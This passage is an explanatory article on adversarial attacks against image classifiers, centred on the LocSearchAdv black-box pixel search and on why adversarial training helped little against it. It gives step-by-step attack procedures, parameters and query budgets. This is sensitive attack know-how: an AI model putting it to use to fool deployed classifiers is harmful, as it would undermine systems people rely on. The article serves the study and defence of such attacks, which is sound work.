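# How well adversarial training protects image classifiers against new local search attacks

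## What are adversarial examples, adversarial training and local search attacks?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture can often make the classifier give the wrong name, and pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from such pictures with their correct names attached. Whether this protects it against a new search for adversarial examples depends on what is new about the search. A classifier may withstand a second run of the search it met in training but still fail against one that works differently, or one that may alter the picture in ways the training never allowed. In an early report, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) reported an average improvement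 of only 1 to 2% even against a second run of their own pixel search.

### From pixels to a loss

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, including frogs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each picture as 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph of a frog is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

A convolutional neural network turns this list into ten scores, one per class. Its first layer consists of filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers called weights. The network slides each filter across the picture, multiplies the colour values underneath by the filter's weights, and adds up the products. A filter may give a large result where it passes over an edge between dark and light, for example. The network sets negative results to zero, then applies a second layer of filters to the output, which can respond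 to combinations of edges. Further layers work the same way, until the last one combines everything into the scores. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the smallest network tried on handwritten digits had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. The larger CIFAR-10 network had hundreds in most layers.

The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The loss then measures how wrong the network is about a picture whose true class is known. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. For a picture of a frog, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if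 it gives "frog" a probability of 0.1.

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises when each number it depends on increases slightly. Ordinary training uses many thousands of labelled pictures to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the 3,072 colour values instead, to learn which way to change each one to raise the loss.

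### Adversarial examples and budgets

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they showed that changes too small to see could alter a network's prediction. An adversarial example is an image altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. This limit is called the attack's budget. It is needed because anyone could fool a classifier by painting over the object in the image. In *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same.

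Three budgets matter here, and their names come from three ways of measuring the size of a change.

- Under an ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") budget every colour value may change, each by at most a small amount. The common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the full range. A value of 120 in the frog picture may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the same goes for all the other values at once.
- An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual limit is 0.5. An attacker could spend it on one value, moving it by half its range, or spread it evenly, in which case each value moves by only about 2.3 steps out of 255.
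- A few-pixel budget (ℓ0, size k) lets the attacker change at most k pixels, each to any valid colour. With k = 20, the attacker may repaint about 2% of the frog picture and must leave the rest alone.

The ℓ∞ and few-pixel budgets hardly overlap. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds the 8/255 limit many times over, while shifting every pixel by a barely visible amount exceeds the 20-pixel limit. The single-pixel change has an ℓ2 length of 1.73, almost the same as shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 (1.74).

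The few-pixel budget, unlike the ℓ∞ budget, is also not convex, which means that a blend of two images within the budget may exceed it. For example, blending two versions of an image that each have 20 changed pixels can produce one with 40. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives this as a reason why both attacking and training are harder under a few-pixel budget. An attacker must choose which pixels to change as well as their new colours, and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024.

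### Attacks with and without the gradient

The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box attackers can compute the gradient.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

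x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, and ε the ℓ∞ limit. The attack raises each colour value by ε if raising it increases the loss, and lowers it by ε otherwise. If the loss were a weighted sum of the colour values, no other change within the limit could increase it more. Each change is tiny, but there are 3,072 of them, all chosen to increase the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the combined effect to make them misclassify the picture.

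They are not exactly linear, though, and the gradient at the original picture describes the loss only close to that picture. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM aims at speed and makes no attempt at an optimal change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

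The picture after t steps is xᵗ, the step size is α, and Π is projection, which moves any colour value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point within a budget of 8/255. Seven such steps could move a value 14/255 from its start, so without projection it could end up outside the budget.

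Black-box attackers cannot use the loss gradient ∇ₓL. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes two main types of black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds images on a substitute network and expects them to fool the target too. In a query attack, the attacker submits altered images to the target and uses its outputs to decide what to try next. Some query attacks need only the predicted class, while others, such as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's pixel search, also use the probability that the network assigns to the true class.

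### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the budget allows, and δ is one such change. The inner problem is to find the most damaging allowed change to each picture, and the outer problem is to find the weights that minimize this worst-case loss on average. If the worst-case loss for a picture is low enough, no attack within the budget can fool the network on that picture, whatever method the attacker uses.

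In practice, training alternates between the two parts. It takes a batch of labelled pictures, runs an attack (the training attack) on the current network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures under their correct labels. It then repeats this with the next batch and the updated network. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on original and attacked pictures equally, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked pictures alone. Danskin's theorem supports the procedure because it shows that, for smooth functions, an adjustment that lowers the loss at the worst change also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in the experiments.

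Adversarial training's weak point is that its attack only approximates the inner maximum, the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause. Zhong and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the attack finds the worst change. Training may therefore lower the losses that one attack can reach while a more damaging change remains elsewhere in the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The losses it reached were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. This is fair evidence for gradient-based attacks within ℓ∞ budgets. It does not settle whether other searches could do better, particularly under gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but gradients do not lead to them.

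### Robust accuracy

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. A strict measure would require the network to classify every image within the budget correctly, but there are too many to check. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows 17 levels for each of 3,072 colour values, which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one image. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the strict measure exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even for networks with a single layer.

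Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may fool the network on pictures where a weaker one failed. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The longer attack exposed more errors in the same network. To tighten the bound, Croce and colleagues run four different attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to break, and count a picture as broken if any attack succeeds.

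### Local search

Local search is a general optimisation method for problems with too many possible solutions to try them all. It starts from a candidate solution, tries small changes to it, decides whether to move to one of the results, and repeats. Four things define a particular local search: what counts as a candidate, which candidates are neighbours of the current one, what objective to lower or raise, and the acceptance rule that decides whether to move.

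For a 20-pixel attack on the frog picture, a candidate is a choice of 20 pixels and a colour for each. A neighbour might differ by restoring one of those pixels to its original colour and repainting a pixel outside the 20. Even if the new colour is limited to the eight that have red, green and blue each at zero or full strength, every candidate has 160,640 such neighbours. The objective could be the probability of "frog", or the margin, which is the score for "frog" minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. A greedy acceptance rule, also known as hill climbing, moves to a neighbour only if it improves the objective. The search can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, where no neighbour is better but a more distant candidate would be.

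A local search can use gradients, and Croce and colleagues count PGD as one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats every few-pixel attack as a method of proposing candidates plus a rule for accepting them, and calculates how much the rule matters when the proposals are blind. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, and the attack works once 10 of its 20 pixels are helpful ones. A search that accepts every blind proposal succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs around 300 steps. The model is idealised because each helpful pixel contributes the same fixed amount, but it explains how a search without gradients can be a serious attack.

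### Three kinds of fresh attack

A fresh attack is one run on the finished network. Reusing old adversarial images is a much easier test. Mądry and colleagues tested their network on images that seven-step PGD had built against an ordinarily trained copy, and it classified 86.0% correctly, nearly as many as without any attack. The network classified only 50.0% correctly, as noted above, when the same method built the images against the network itself.

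The mildest new attack on an adversarially trained network reuses the attack method from training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with FGSM and then attacked it with FGSM. It misclassified 17.9% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network of the same kind without adversarial training. The improvement is large, but the network had been trained against this same method.

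A different attack within the same budget is a harder test than rerunning the training attack, because it may find permitted changes that the training attack tended to miss. Mądry and colleagues kept the 8/255 limit but replaced the loss that PGD maximizes with one devised by Carlini and Wagner. Robust accuracy was 46.8%, against 50.0% when they reran the training attack. This is a mild example, since the new attack still followed gradients and took 30 steps where training had used seven; plain PGD lowered accuracy slightly more in 20 steps. A search that uses only output scores would differ more from the training attack while staying within the budget. So would a search limited to changing 20 pixels, used against a network trained with a limit of 120, since every image it can produce was already permitted in training.

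An attack with a different budget can make changes outside the set S over which training maximised the loss. If a network is trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and an attacker repaints 20 pixels of the frog in any colour, even a perfect solution of the min-max problem would give no guarantee for the repainted picture. Some protection may still carry over. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network under an ℓ∞ budget, and it kept quite good accuracy when PGD attacked it under a generous ℓ2 budget. Experiments are needed to find out whether something similar happens with a few repainted pixels.

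## How does a greedy local search find pixels that fool a network?

Before they built their search, LocSearchAdv, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried a simpler method. They picked a pixel at random, gave it an extreme colour, and found that the network often no longer named the picture correctly. But many of these colours could not occur in a real picture, and they designed LocSearchAdv to work without such colours.

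### One random pixel

Networks usually work on normalised images, whose colour values run over a range around zero, for example from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. The rule for changing a pixel, PERT, replaces each of its three colour values as follows:

new value = p × sign(old value)

The sign is +1 for a positive value, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The strength of the change is set by p. With p = 1, a value of 0.8 becomes 1 and a value of −0.3 becomes −1. With p = 100, the same two values become 100 and −100, far outside the range.

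Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it in this way makes the network misclassify the image. They drew 1,000 test images from each dataset, kept those the network classified correctly, and tried half as many random pixels as each image contains. On CIFAR-10, almost 80% of the pixels were critical on average at p = 100. Even p = 1 sometimes made the network label an automobile as a truck or a cat as a dog. Critical pixels were rarer in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where most pixels are background. They were also rarer in STL10, whose photographs have 96 by 96 pixels, so each pixel probably matters less. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the experiment changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. Here too, stronger changes made more of the sets critical.

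The 80% figure does not apply to a few-pixel budget, which allows only valid colours. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used an evolutionary search, restricted to valid colours, to find the best single pixel to change. The search fooled Network-in-Network, one of the two network designs in the 2016 experiments, on 35.2% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Most images therefore needed either a better search or more than one altered pixel.

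### The steps of LocSearchAdv

LocSearchAdv alters several pixels, keeps their colours valid, and chooses them by their effect. Its objective is the probability that the network gives to the true class, which it tries to lower. The search works in rounds:

1. Take a list of candidate pixels. In the first round, this is a random 10% of the image.
2. Change each candidate on its own with PERT, and query the network for the probability of the true class each time.
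3. Rank the candidates by how far that probability fell.
4. Discard the test images. In the current image, alter the best t candidates together, using a second rule, CYCLIC.
5. Stop if the true label has left the network's top k predictions. (This k counts labels, not pixels. With k = 1, any wrong answer is a success.)
6. Otherwise, draw a square around each pixel just altered, reaching d pixels in every direction. The pixels in these squares are the candidates for the next round.

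The test images in step 2 may contain impossible colours because they are only used to rank the pixels. The alterations in step 4 stay in the image, so CYCLIC keeps them valid. It multiplies each colour value by a number r between 0 and 2. If the result falls outside the valid range, CYCLIC wraps it round to the other end by adding or subtracting the full width of the range.

If pixel values range from −1 to 1 and r = 3/2, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.6. A value of 0.8 becomes 1.2, which is too high, so the rule subtracts 2 to get −0.8. Strong colours, with values further than two thirds from zero, wrap round in this way and move by at least 1.5, while mid-tones move by at most a third.

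The two rules can change a pixel in opposite directions. For example, PERT with a large p raises the value 0.8, while CYCLIC lowers it. The ranking therefore identifies pixels that matter to the network, but it does not establish that the actual alteration will help. LocSearchAdv chooses pixels greedily but, unlike hill climbing, keeps the altered image even if the true class has become more probable. In a later workshop version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say that the choice of PERT is not very important and that they use it because it is simple.

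### One round on a small image

Suppose a grey image of 6 by 6 pixels shows a frog, and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.92. The search starts with four random pixels, about 10% of the image. It uses p = 3 to test pixels and r = 3/2 to alter t = 2 pixels per round. All the values and probabilities below are invented.

| Pixel (row, column) | Value | Test value | Probability of "frog" in the test | Fall |
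|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.8 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| (4, 3) | −0.4 | −3 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| (2, 5) | −0.2 | −3 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| (6, 6) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.93 | −0.01 |

Pixels (2, 2) and (4, 3) cause the largest falls in the probability of "frog". CYCLIC changes the first from 0.8 to −0.8 and the second from −0.4 to −0.6. The search then queries the network with both pixels altered. Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.70. This is a smaller fall than in either test, because the real alterations are weaker. "Frog" is still the top prediction, so the search continues.

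With d = 1, the next candidates lie in two squares of 3 by 3 pixels. The squares share two pixels, so together they cover 16. Two of these are the pixels just altered, which the search temporarily skips, so 14 candidates remain. The first round took five queries, four for the tests and one for the final check.

The published pseudocode sorts the test images by the probability of the true class in descending order and takes the first t, which in this example would select the two useless pixels, (6, 6) and (2, 5). This order is a slip, since the surrounding text describes pixels that cause a larger decrease in that probability as more useful. Royal Bank of Canada's *localsearch.py*, part of the open-source attack library AdverTorch, correctly sorts in ascending order.

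### Settings and the number of queries

In their experiments, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan allowed up to 150 rounds and altered five pixels per round, with d = 5 and r = 3/2. The search could therefore alter up to 750 pixels, or 73% of a CIFAR-10 image. That is a very large budget for a few-pixel attack, but most successful runs altered far fewer pixels.

During the search, they raised p if the true class's probability stayed close to one in the tests, and lowered it if the average probability fell below about 0.3. They also excluded each altered pixel from the next 30 rounds to avoid repeatedly changing the most sensitive ones. A second alteration can undo the first. For example, CYCLIC turns 0.8 into −0.8, and then −0.8 back into 0.8.

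On a CIFAR-10 image, the first round tests 102 of the 1,024 pixels and takes 103 queries including the final check. In later rounds each square reaches five pixels in every direction and thus measures 11 by 11. Five squares hold at most 605 candidates, which makes 606 queries with the check. A run through all 150 rounds would need at most

103 + 149 × 606 = 90,397 queries.

Overlapping squares, image borders and the 30-round ban reduce this number. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's limit of 500 candidates per round is a little too low, because they count each side of a square as 10 pixels.

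Most runs on CIFAR-10 are much shorter. Altering 40 pixels, close to the average for successful attacks, takes eight rounds and at most 4,345 queries. The workshop version makes a second error here, stating that the number of altered pixels also bounds the average number of queries. The first round alone takes more than a hundred queries and alters five pixels. A later comparison, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), reports an average of 17,000 queries for an attack with 70% success on CIFAR-10. That success rate fits a targeted version of the search, which aims at one particular wrong label. Successful targeted runs altered about 65 pixels on average, so the queries outnumbered the altered pixels by more than two hundred to one.

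Even so, each round of the search tests only a fraction of the pixels in a large image. LocSearchAdv tests about 5,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 ImageNet image in its first round and at most 605 in each later round, however large the image is. CornerSearch, a later few-pixel attack, begins by trying eight extreme colours at every pixel. *Sparse-RS* (2020) reports that this takes 401,408 queries for an ImageNet image of the same size. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 1,024 pixels and *GreedyPixel* (2025), a more recent pixel-by-pixel attack, needs 8,192 queries to go through them all once.

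Attack libraries implement LocSearchAdv differently. The *Score-based attacks* page of the Foolbox manual lists the original 150 rounds, five pixels per round and d = 5 as defaults, but fixes p at 10. The AdverTorch code defaults to ten rounds and tests at most 128 candidates in each. It also starts every round from the original image, so the alterations do not accumulate unless the user switches on compatibility with Foolbox. Testing a network against this default version therefore uses a much weaker search than the 2016 original.

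### Results on ordinarily trained networks

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared LocSearchAdv with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, on networks trained without adversarial examples. The table gives the networks' error rates before and after each attack. The last column gives the average share of pixels that LocSearchAdv altered in its successful attacks. SVHN is a set of photographed digits.

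| Dataset and network | Error before | Error after LocSearchAdv | Error after FGSM | Pixels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 11.65% | 97.63% | 70.69% | 3.75% |
| SVHN, Network-in-Network | 9.71% | 97.06% | 48.62% | 4.51% |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network | 0.33% | 91.42% | 1.65% | 2.24% |
| STL10, Network-in-Network | 29.81% | 58.17% | 54.85% | 1.20% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 85.51% | 0.43% |
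| ImageNet, VGG ILSVRC 19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 85.05% | 0.55% |

On CIFAR-10, the search reduced robust accuracy to 2.37%, counting images the network already misclassified as errors. Among the images it had classified correctly, the search fooled the network on 97.3%, changing about 38 of the 1,024 pixels on average. In 2016 this was a striking result for an attack that used only the network's output.

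The comparison with FGSM is less informative, because the two attacks had different budgets and FGSM did unusually badly here. It raised the error on MNIST only to 1.65%, although it had fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinarily trained digit classifier on most images. All four Network-in-Network models in the table use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to stabilise training. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan noticed that FGSM worked poorly on such networks, and it produced no adversarial examples on the batch-normalised versions of VGG, their other network design. The two attacks were much closer on a CIFAR-10 Network-in-Network without batch normalisation, where FGSM reached an error of 93.67% and LocSearchAdv 97.89%.

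STL10 was the hardest dataset for the local search, which fooled Network-in-Network on only about 40% of the images it had classified correctly. Without batch normalisation, FGSM did far better, raising the error to 87.16%, against 52.65% for the local search. An STL10 image has nine times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit of 750 pixels covers only 8% of it. Image size cannot fully explain the result, however, because ImageNet images are larger still, and the search succeeded on about 85% of those that VGG CNN-S had classified correctly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, which may make the top label easier to change. On the deeper ILSVRC 19 network, the search succeeded on just under half of the correctly classified images, and each success took 74 seconds on average, compared with less than a second on CIFAR-10.

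The search succeeded less often when the goal was harder. To push the true label out of the top four predictions on CIFAR-10, it altered about 7% of the pixels and raised the error from 1.84% to 60%. The targeted version's success rate ranged from 21% of images when the target was "frog" to 72% when it was "bird".

LocSearchAdv usually finds an adversarial example, but it alters many more pixels than necessary. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) compared it with their own attack, CornerSearch, which ranks all single-pixel changes once and then tries random combinations that favour the highest-ranked changes. On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch fooled the network on 99.56% of the images and altered 2.75 pixels on average, against 38.4 for LocSearchAdv. The original code and models were not available, so Croce and Hein trained their own Network-in-Network and took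 LocSearchAdv's figures from the 2016 paper. Differences between the two networks are unlikely to explain the fourteenfold gap in altered pixels.

Croce and Hein explain that when an attack builds up its set of pixels round by round, a poor early choice can spoil the rest of the search. LocSearchAdv adds to this problem by taking later candidates only from the area around earlier choices. CYCLIC also offers just one new colour for each pixel, although the budget would allow any. A network may therefore withstand LocSearchAdv at 20 altered pixels and still have adversarial examples with only two or three altered pixels. Few-pixel attacks have improved since, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) names BruSLe, an attack from 2024, as the state of the art among those that use output scores.

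### Why the search needs no gradient

An attacker who cannot compute the gradient can still change the image and query the network to see how it responds. In the finite difference method, the attacker changes one colour value by a small amount δ, queries the network, and divides the change in the loss by δ. This estimates one entry of the gradient, so the attacker has to repeat the process for every colour value. *Prior Convictions* (2018) counts 268,204 queries for one complete estimate on an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values.

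LocSearchAdv makes a cruder measurement, changing all three colour values of a pixel at once, by a large amount, and doing so for a few hundred pixels at a time. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe the resulting ranking as an implicit approximation to the gradient. They tested the idea with saliency maps, which rate each pixel by how steeply the probability of the true class changes with its colour values. Computing such a map requires the true gradient, which the search does not use. On ImageNet, the top tenth of pixels by saliency contained more than 23% of the pixels that LocSearchAdv altered, compared with about 10% expected from a random choice.

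The search finds sensitive pixels more often than chance would. But the significance test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats about 200 altered pixels as independent draws, when the search picks pixels close to one another. Up to 77% of the altered pixels also lay outside the most sensitive tenth. This is understandable, because the search starts from a random 10% of the image and measures the effect of large changes, while saliency describes the effect of very small ones.

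Large test changes may help when gradients mislead. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) warns that many robust training methods create a plateau around each image, where the output hardly changes, and that this hides the gradient from numerical estimates as well. A small change of size δ keeps the image on the plateau, but setting a pixel to an extreme colour may move the image off it. If every single-pixel test leaves the probability unchanged, LocSearchAdv cannot rank the pixels and its choice is arbitrary. Randomness inside the network also hinders the search, because the same image then gets a different score each time.

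The search does not use the network's internals. Su and colleagues note that their one-pixel attack needs only the output probabilities, so it can attack networks that have no usable gradient. The same is true of LocSearchAdv. Its scores come from the network under attack, so if the weights change, the next search ranks the pixels afresh. Finished adversarial images are fixed and often fail on a different network. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan built images against one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on variants with other filter sizes, numbers of layers or learning rates. Only 25% to 43% of the images also fooled the variants. For their brief test of adversarial training, they therefore reran the search on the retrained networks.

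## What did the 2016 test of adversarial training against local search show?

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report their test in a single sentence, writing that after adversarial training, the networks' resistance to new local search attacks improved "only marginally (on average between 1-2%)". Such a small gain is surprising because they apparently reran the attack used in training, which is usually the easiest test to pass.

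Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan give no table for this test and do not name the networks or datasets. They also do not say how many adversarial images they used, whether they made them once or kept making new ones during training, or whether the 1 to 2% means percentage points. The type of training is unclear too, because they mention fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a finished network, as an alternative. They regarded defences as outside the scope of their work, and suggested monitoring an attacker's queries instead.

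The 2017 workshop version by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan repeats the sentence almost word for word and adds no data. *Security Matters*, a 2018 survey of the field by Li, Li and colleagues, describes the local search but does not repeat the figure there or in its discussion of adversarial training. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test.

### How small is 1 to 2%?

If the 1 to 2% figure is in percentage points, adversarial training would lower the error of the CIFAR-10 Network-in-Network under attack from 97.6% to about 96%. The network would withstand the search on roughly 340 to 440 of the 10,000 test pictures, compared with 237 before. Reducing the error rate by 1 to 2% of its previous value would have almost the same effect. But if robust accuracy rose by 1 to 2% of its previous value, the network would withstand the search on only two to five more pictures. On all three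 readings, the error under attack stays above 95%.

A difference this small could also be due to chance. If the test used 1,000 pictures, as the random-pixel experiment did, the choice of pictures alone would typically shift the difference by about 0.8 points. Retraining a network from different random starting weights adds more variation, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan mention no repeated runs. The error varied by far more than 1 to 2 points between network designs. Among their ordinarily trained networks with batch normalisation, the local search produced an error on SVHN of 97.06% for Network-in-Network and 81.10% for VGG.

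### The explanation from 2016

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan explain the small gain by the kind of image their search produces. Their argument has three steps, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. The search changes only some of the pixels, so its changes are localised.
2. Images with such changes do not represent the distribution of the original data. In other words, they are unlike the pictures in the dataset.
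3. Training on images unlike the original data does little to help a network resist the next attack.

The search satisfies the first premise by design. The second is plausible, since photographs rarely contain scattered pixels with inverted colours. The third is doubtful, because other attacks also produce images unlike natural data. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* describes adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely finds. Li and colleagues cite work in which statistical tests could tell adversarial examples from normal data. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their training images are unlikely to occur naturally, yet training on them made their digit classifier much more resistant to FGSM.

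The difference between the training images and natural data therefore cannot fully explain the result. To resist a new attack, a classifier should be trained on images that resemble the ones the attack will produce. Two runs of LocSearchAdv produce the same general kind of image, even if that kind is unnatural.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) made a similar argument in *DeepFool* to explain errors on unaltered images. They introduced a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a network's answer. They also fine-tuned networks on FGSM images, which raised a Network-in-Network's error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 11.5% to 21.2%. They attributed the increase to overly large changes, which made the training images unrepresentative of the original data. This is a reasonable explanation for errors on unaltered images, which come from the original distribution,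 but it does not directly apply to errors on attacked ones.

Training on images with large changes may also make a network less resistant to attack. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled or tripled the size of DeepFool's changes before fine-tuning, the resulting network was less robust. LocSearchAdv changes few pixels but can change each one strongly, so training on its images might have had a similar effect.

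Another possibility is that the attack removes information the network needs. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* argues that adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy against such attacks, such as a 2-by-2-pixel black mask over part of a CIFAR-10 image. LocSearchAdv also overwrites pixels that matter to the network. But this cannot be a general obstacle to training against few-pixel attacks, because the later methods sAT and sTRADES achieved large gains.

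### Stored and newly made training images

The result may instead have come from the way the training images were made. One method is to attack the original network once, store the images and train on them repeatedly. The other is to attack the current network at every training step. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* counts only the second as adversarial training, but in 2016 the term covered both.

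Stored images can go out of date because they were built against weights that training then changes. The network can learn to classify them correctly while a new search finds other pixels that fool it. Once a stored image no longer fools the network, training on it helps less. LocSearchAdv's images seem especially likely to go out of date, since at most 43% of them fooled variants of the network they were built against.

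Making new adversarial images throughout training would have been slow. A successful LocSearchAdv attack on a CIFAR-10 picture took 0.68 seconds on average, compared with about 0.01 seconds for FGSM. One LocSearchAdv pass through the 50,000 training pictures would therefore take more than nine hours on a single graphics processor, and a hundred passes would take over five weeks. Making the images once and storing them would have been the practical choice for a brief test, but whether Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did so is unknown.

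### Early experiments, 2013 to 2016

In the earliest experiment, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues were already updating their adversarial examples during training, continuously replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. A small digit classifier trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network that used only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, achieved about 1.3%. The gain appeared only when they also made adversarial changes to the outputs of the network's inner layers. All these errors were measured on unaltered digits, so they do not show how well the network resists attack.

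Goodfellow and colleagues made new FGSM images at every training step. They then tested the finished network on FGSM images built against it and on images built against the original network. The error was 17.9% on the first set and 19.6% on the second, so the network had learned more than a fixed set of pictures. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error under FGSM at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, close to the 89.4% of an ordinary network. To protect the network, training therefore had to use changes that raised the loss rather than just any unnatural change.

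Training on stored adversarial images could also make networks harder to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made one set of DeepFool images for each network and fine-tuned the network on it for five epochs, or passes through the set. When they reran DeepFool, the average change needed to fool the Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 had grown by about 40%, and on MNIST the increase was about 50%.

Gains were smaller in a later experiment with a small stored pool. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern of small changes that fools a network on most pictures. They computed ten such patterns for VGG-F, an ImageNet network, and added them to about half of the training pictures during five epochs of fine-tuning. A newly computed pattern then fooled the network on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the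 procedure with ten new patterns, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes a similar pattern for meaningless images that networks confidently classify as digits. Retrained networks learned to recognise these as fooling images, but new batches still fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining. The comparison with LocSearchAdv is loose because these images were not altered photographs, but the result suggests that making new images only between rounds of training may not be enough to protect a network.

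Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Half of the 32 images in each batch were adversarial. They generated new ones at every training step, using a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the network considers least likely, and varied the ℓ∞ limit at random up to 16/255. Under the same attack with a limit of 16/255, the adversarially trained network was 73.9% accurate, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network.

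They then took many small steps towards the least likely class instead of one large step, within the same budget. Against this attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. The improvement is as small as the one Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported, but here the attack differed from the one used in training. Against another many-step attack, which moves the picture away from its true class, accuracy fell from 25.9% to 23.2%.

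Kurakin and colleagues also found that testing a network with the same attack used in training can overstate its robustness. FGSM uses the true label to construct its changes to an image, and a network can learn to infer the label from those changes. On ImageNet, networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. This label leaking hardly affects the earlier digit results. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far too few to explain the large fall in error.

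The table compares the experiments that measured resistance to a fresh attack.

| Experiment | Training images | Fresh attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST | FGSM, new at every step | Training attack rerun | Error fell from 89.4% to 17.9% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2015), CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, stored | Training attack rerun | Change needed grew by about 40% |
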